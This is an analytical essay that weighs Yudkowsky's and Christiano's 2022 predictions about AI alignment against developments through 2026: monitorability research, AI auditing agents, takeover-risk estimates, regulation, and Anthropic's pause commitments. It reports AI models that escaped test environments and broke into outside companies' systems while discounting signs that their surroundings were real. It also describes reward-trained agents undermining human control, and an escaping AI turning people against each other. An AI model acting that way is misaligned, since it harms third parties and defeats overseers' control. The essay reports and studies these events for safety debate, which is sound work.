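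Researchers can also detect when oversight of AI is getting worse. In May 2026 Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, drew on 25 expert interviews and other research to describe how people's ability to oversee AI was likely to erode. AISI then tracked the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI. In December Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Item 38 of "AGI Ruin" is too sweeping if it means that researchers only publish claims of success. Still, being able to measure the decline is little reason for reassurance.

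### What the money has bought

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. The number doing technical research rose from 300 to 600, and the number doing policy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to 500. The technical side was still the size of one or two large university departments, which fits Christiano's claim in disagreement 11 that society has put very little effort into the problem.

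Funders have also put in more money, though the known grants are far smaller than Yudkowsky's billion dollars. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, invited proposals for technical research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. The UK government launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million, and the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists it as a research investment. What AI companies spend is harder to count, because their alignment researchers share computers and colleagues with product teams.

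In early 2022 ARC ran a small experiment on what money can buy by offering prizes for ideas about ELK. It received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, at a total cost of $274,000. It published the main ideas along with ways they could fail, and none of them solved the problem. Yudkowsky could fairly call most of the proposals noise, but ARC could sort them fairly easily because it could reject a proposal by describing a case in which it goes wrong.

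Most alignment work has no test that clear. To say what share of a grant produced noise, a funder would have to know which results were real progress, and according to item 38, nobody can tell. Yudkowsky's claim about money is therefore hard to test separately from his claim about recognizing progress. Experiments like the hidden-goal game suggest that funding is more productive where researchers know the right answer in advance.

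### AI as an alignment researcher

Christiano argued in disagreement 7 that AI would become useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. He expected AI systems to help in small ways at first, such as generating ideas and spotting problems with them. He thought that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. He granted that this wouldn't eliminate the problem, because it wasn't obvious why AIs would solve alignment if humans couldn't.

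Christiano's prediction that AI would help with alignment research in small ways has come true. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave AI agents the same hidden-goal puzzle that the human teams had worked on. A single agent solved it 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

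AI now does a substantial amount of ordinary research work at AI companies. In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents did these tasks without help. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

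At Anthropic, AI may already be close to the doubling Christiano had in mind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

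So Christiano seems to have been right that AI would speed up research well before it could overpower anyone. But neither set of figures shows whether alignment research sped up as much as other research, and there is some reason to doubt that it did. METR measured the speed-up on well-specified tasks, and many of alignment's hardest problems are hard to specify. In disagreement 19, Christiano says that checking an answer is much easier than finding one in virtually every domain. That would help a lot if it held for alignment, but the dispute over the newer Claude models is partly about how to check.

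Even if AI speeds up alignment research and AI development equally, that might not help much. Suppose alignment needs six more years of research and dangerous AI needs four. If AI doubles the pace of both, alignment takes three years and dangerous AI takes two. Dangerous AI still arrives first, and governments have half as long to react. Christiano's disagreement 7 is a good argument against the claim that self-improving AI will outpace alignment research by default. But to be optimistic, we'd need alignment research to speed up more than everything else, or someone to slow everything else down.

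### Where the two sides stand now

Yudkowsky hasn't softened his view of alignment research. In "An Alchemy, Not a Science", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares compare people trying to align AI today to alchemists, who had plenty of recipes and confidence but no theory of what they were doing. They think humanity's current knowledge and skill are nowhere near enough for the task.

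In August 2026 Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, a former AISI researcher who was now chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they began by stating beliefs and raising or lowering a hand to show how much they disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligent AI to be beyond current human institutions "or their close neighbors". Irving indicated strong disagreement.

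Other working researchers are more worried than Irving's raised hand might suggest. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) says that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", and that if he had to choose, he would probably pick Claude 3 Opus's considered values over a median human's. Yet he remains very worried about future models. His view is hard to reconcile with the claim that the field has achieved nothing, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's main argument, which was always about systems much stronger than today's.

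Christiano sounds gloomier about the near term than he did in 2022. He joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, and his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) cites "the continued difficulty of alignment" as one reason to expect a meaningful risk of losing control very soon. He puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and says the AI industry is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He also says that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and that recent incidents suggest this can lead agents to undermine human control in practice as well as in theory.

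Two months later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of AI taking over within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This may not be much of a change, since 4% is already slightly closer to 10% than to 1% in terms of ratios. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, sums up Christiano's message more starkly, as a 50% chance of disaster if developers develop AI as fast as they can.

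His hopes still depend on disagreement 7. By Patel's account, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for models that cheat to earn reward will help for the next few generations of AI. He doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting us control superintelligence, and the hope is that AIs will work out the solution while they are rapidly improving AI. But in his September statement, Christiano says such rapid improvement would make the technical alignment problem even harder.

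## How governments and AI companies have responded

If alignment research can't keep up with AI by itself, someone has to slow AI down. In 2022, neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had much confidence that anyone would. No government had yet faced a dangerous AI, so people argued from how governments had handled other problems, the most recent big one being COVID.

### The lesson of COVID

COVID had lowered Christiano's confidence in humanity, but Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, drew a more hopeful lesson from it in the comments on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He pointed out that governments' early responses ranged from very poor in the US to quite competent in Taiwan. He estimated that a good early response was only one to two standard deviations better than the median government's, so bad responses weren't inevitable.

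A standard deviation measures how widely results spread around the average. On a normal curve, about 16% of governments would be at least one standard deviation above the median, and about 2.3% would be at least two above it. Out of roughly 195 countries, about 31 would have a good response if the threshold were one standard deviation, or about 4 if it were two.

Kulveit is right that this isn't hopeless, but the same numbers imply worse odds for AI. New Zealand could keep a virus out for a long time by closing its borders, but that wouldn't protect any country from a superintelligence built elsewhere. The US and Chinese governments probably matter most. If each independently had a 16% chance of responding well, the chance that both would is only about 2.5%. At 2.3% each, it would be about 0.05%. Governments do copy each other, which would raise the joint odds, though never above either government's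 own odds of responding well.

Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that AI would be a harder problem for governments than COVID. Kulveit replied that AI, unlike COVID, may threaten states themselves, which gives them a stronger reason to act. That's true, but a threatened state may also decide to build dangerous AI first. In agreement 5, Christiano says there are strong social and political pressures to spend much more time on how AI shapes existing conflicts and shifts power.

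### Persuading governments or overpowering them

In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky says somebody has to perform a "pivotal act", one action big enough to stop everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His stand-in example is using an aligned AI to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers train AI on. Christiano argues against this way of thinking in Disagreement 6 of his reply.

Christiano argues that a lab powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret, and how strongly and effectively governments would respond. He says that preferring this route to ordinary policy work would require extreme confidence about the details of policy. Someone who knew government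 much better than he does might have grounds for that confidence, but he doesn't think Yudkowsky does.

Arithmetic supports Christiano's point that the policy change has a better chance than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving. Suppose the odds of survival are 1 in 10,000, as in Christiano's shorthand, and a worldwide limit on powerful computers would save humanity half the time. Then the chance of getting the limit can't be higher than 1 in 5,000. It's hard to see how anyone could know enough about international politics to be sure the chance is that low. But this is an argument only against extreme pessimism, since humanity would still be in terrible shape if a good policy had a 2% chance.

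Christiano has since described how a strong government response could go wrong. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he said that an AI trying to escape human control could recruit human allies and turn people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, an ordinary person couldn't tell whether the AI had caused the problem or the government or a tech company was abusing AI. Disagreement 6 was about a developer seizing power, and in that case governments would at least know whom to stop.

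### How much time institutions have

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, argued in the comments that if Christiano came to expect powerful AI sooner, he should also trust institutions less. Christiano then gave about a 15% chance of a singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, by 2030. In 2023 he gave Patel similar figures, 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

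In November 2026 Christiano told Patel that there was a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless developers slowed down. In 2022 he had given less than half that probability for a period of more than seven years. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

Christiano has moved a long way towards Kokotajlo on timing. A law that takes three years to pass is a reasonable answer to a danger that arrives in 2040, but it would come too late for one that arrives next year. If Kokotajlo's 2022 argument was right, Christiano should also have lost some faith in institutions, and his statement in September that the industry isn't on track suggests that he has.

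### Whether a warning shot would help

Some people hope that a "warning shot", a harmful but survivable AI incident, will prompt society to act in time. Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2022) argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* that governments had already failed an easier test of whether they would respond to such a warning.

Soares's example is gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more deadly in order to study them. COVID killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, so it should have been an excellent time to ban this research. The public often pays for the research, and Soares says its only backers are half a dozen researchers who think it's cool and might be helpful. Yet people who had tried hard to get governments to act on pandemics had achieved "approximately nothing". AI has enormous commercial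 interests behind it, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is less clear.

Soares considers two replies. One is that governments may not have to do anything very large or precise for AI to go well, a view he says he doesn't really understand. The other is that the sensible advisers were too junior in 2021 and will have more influence later. He has some sympathy for this, but asks why they would have so much more influence in 2041.

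The only counterargument Kokotajlo found viable was that a government can be bad at one thing and still be good at something harder. He thought this might justify about a 10% hope of sane behaviour. Someone else in the comments suggested nuclear weapons as an example, because they spread very slowly even though far more countries would have wanted them than ever wanted gain-of-function research. But the US and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading, and they could pressure smaller states that depended on them for protection. Another commenter recalled Anders Sandberg's finding that things are easy to ban when nobody much wants them, but plenty of people want AGI.

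Soares's main example, that "approximately nothing" was done about dangerous gain-of-function research, is no longer true of the US. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson says in *Caring, the problem within* that progress took 13 years and finally came through an executive order by President Trump. European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia haven't followed. Such a slow and limited response is still a rather bleak precedent for anyone hoping for a sane response to AI.

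### When AI agents broke into real systems

Several real warning shots came in the summer of 2026, though they did far less harm than a pandemic. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's developers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN's "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing" (August 2026) and The Indian Express's "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI" (September 2026) reported similar incidents involving models from Meta and Google.

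In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the setup was not the only cause and that the models had behaved in a misaligned way, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. This fits Christiano's expectation that developers would be able to see and study failures before the first critical try. One commenter had told Soares that the main use of a warning shot is to show people that the risk is real, so that more of them work on alignment and companies find it easier to adopt safety measures, even if governments do nothing.

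The AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as the first real test of the EU's AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August and can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

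Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations in December, though they could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. On that schedule, the investigations would begin five or six months after OpenAI's disclosure.

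There may also be a gap in the law, because the AI Act exempts research and the break-ins happened during tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A law that let regulators examine a finished product but not the experiment that went wrong would be a good example of what Yudkowsky means by civilizational inadequacy. Still, the EU could respond within months because it already had rules in place. One reply to Soares had predicted that governments would do best where they already had a standard procedure, and that the EU would probably export its AI rules as it had exported its internet rules.

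In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill hasn't become law. In November, Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

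Both men could have predicted a bill that didn't pass. But members of Congress who propose to ban superintelligence aren't shrugging in the way Yudkowsky describes in item 43, so the bill fits Christiano's more moderate pessimism slightly better. The European response was real but slow, which fits both men's views. I wouldn't treat any of this as a decisive test of Soares's argument, because a government that responds mildly to a few break-ins hasn't necessarily failed. The same response to a much more harmful incident would be strong evidence for him.

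### What Anthropic promised and what it did

Christiano has put more hope in company policies than Yudkowsky has. By 2023 he was leading a push to get AI labs to adopt "responsible scaling policies", in which a developer says what dangerous abilities it will test for, what protections those abilities would require, and when it will stop if it doesn't have those protections. In "Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation" (October 2023), he wrote that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's reduced risk, partly because it made a pause more likely if the company couldn't put protections in place quickly enough. He also thought such policies made effective regulation more likely, and said he'd have had significant reservations about them otherwise. He expected a global, enforced pause to reduce risk further, but thought it would be politically difficult and have serious downsides,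 and didn't want it to be the only option.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. More than a thousand people later signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited this decision, according to "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (The Next Web, November 2026). The decision closely fits Yudkowsky's expectations. A promise to stop matters most when a company has the most to lose by stopping, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before anyone had made it stop. The decision also weakens Christiano's 2023 argument, which relied partly on that promise.

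Outside scrutiny has gone better. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them, though it could have vetoed METR's October review of its risk report. This fits Christiano's hopes better than Yudkowsky's, because a company exposed itself to criticism it could have avoided. But METR can only publish its findings, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator that can punish the bank.

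On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The delay looks like the pause Anthropic had stopped promising. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. If so, it isn't an example of a warning shot leading a company to act, even though it came a few months after several warning shots.

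The six-week delay also does little to postpone dangerous capabilities. In "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the postponement as a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic, and its competitors haven't promised to wait.

Both men can find support in this episode. Christiano can point to a developer that slowed down a little although nothing forced it to, while Yudkowsky would presumably say that a few days are worth almost nothing. I think the estimate is weak evidence about Anthropic's sincerity compared with what it shows about acting alone, because even a company that fully meant to slow AI down couldn't do much by itself.

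### What each man wants now

Within a year of publishing "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky was asking governments for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. In "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", a March 2023 essay for Time, he wrote that countries should track GPUs and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He said he hadn't signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause because it asked for too little. He and Soares called for an international halt again in their 2025 book.

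This brought Yudkowsky's proposals closer to disagreement 6, though not his confidence that they would succeed. Someone can think a treaty is very unlikely and still ask for one if they think the alternatives are all worse.

In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where his job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. He is still a senior technical adviser at its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, and on the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. To avoid a conflict of interest, he stays out of the government's OpenAI-related matters and all of its model evaluations, which are the work it hired him to do.

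Christiano's own proposals have become more drastic. When he joined OpenAI's board, he said that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would need domestic and international coordination, and that developers should slow down where necessary in the meantime. In November, speaking as a private citizen, he called on AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they had better security. He reasoned that if a rival could steal a company's methods, the company couldn't safely slow down later because the rival might race ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that fixing the problem would take at least months, possibly six to twelve.

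The pause Christiano favors is much shorter and narrower than the halt Yudkowsky wants, and he admitted that few people share his view. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it, but didn't say what position anyone held. His view of policy in 2022 was similar, in that he thought people could act but might well not.

Other forecasters are still asking for the plan that Yudkowsky found missing in item 42. When Kokotajlo debated the researcher Ege Erdil in November 2026, he put the chance of AI surpassing all human experts before 2029 at over 50%, while Erdil put it at around 20%. But by Patel's account, they agreed that either number was high enough that civilization needed a sensible plan. They also agreed that if superintelligence requires a global treaty, it would help to stop antagonizing China.
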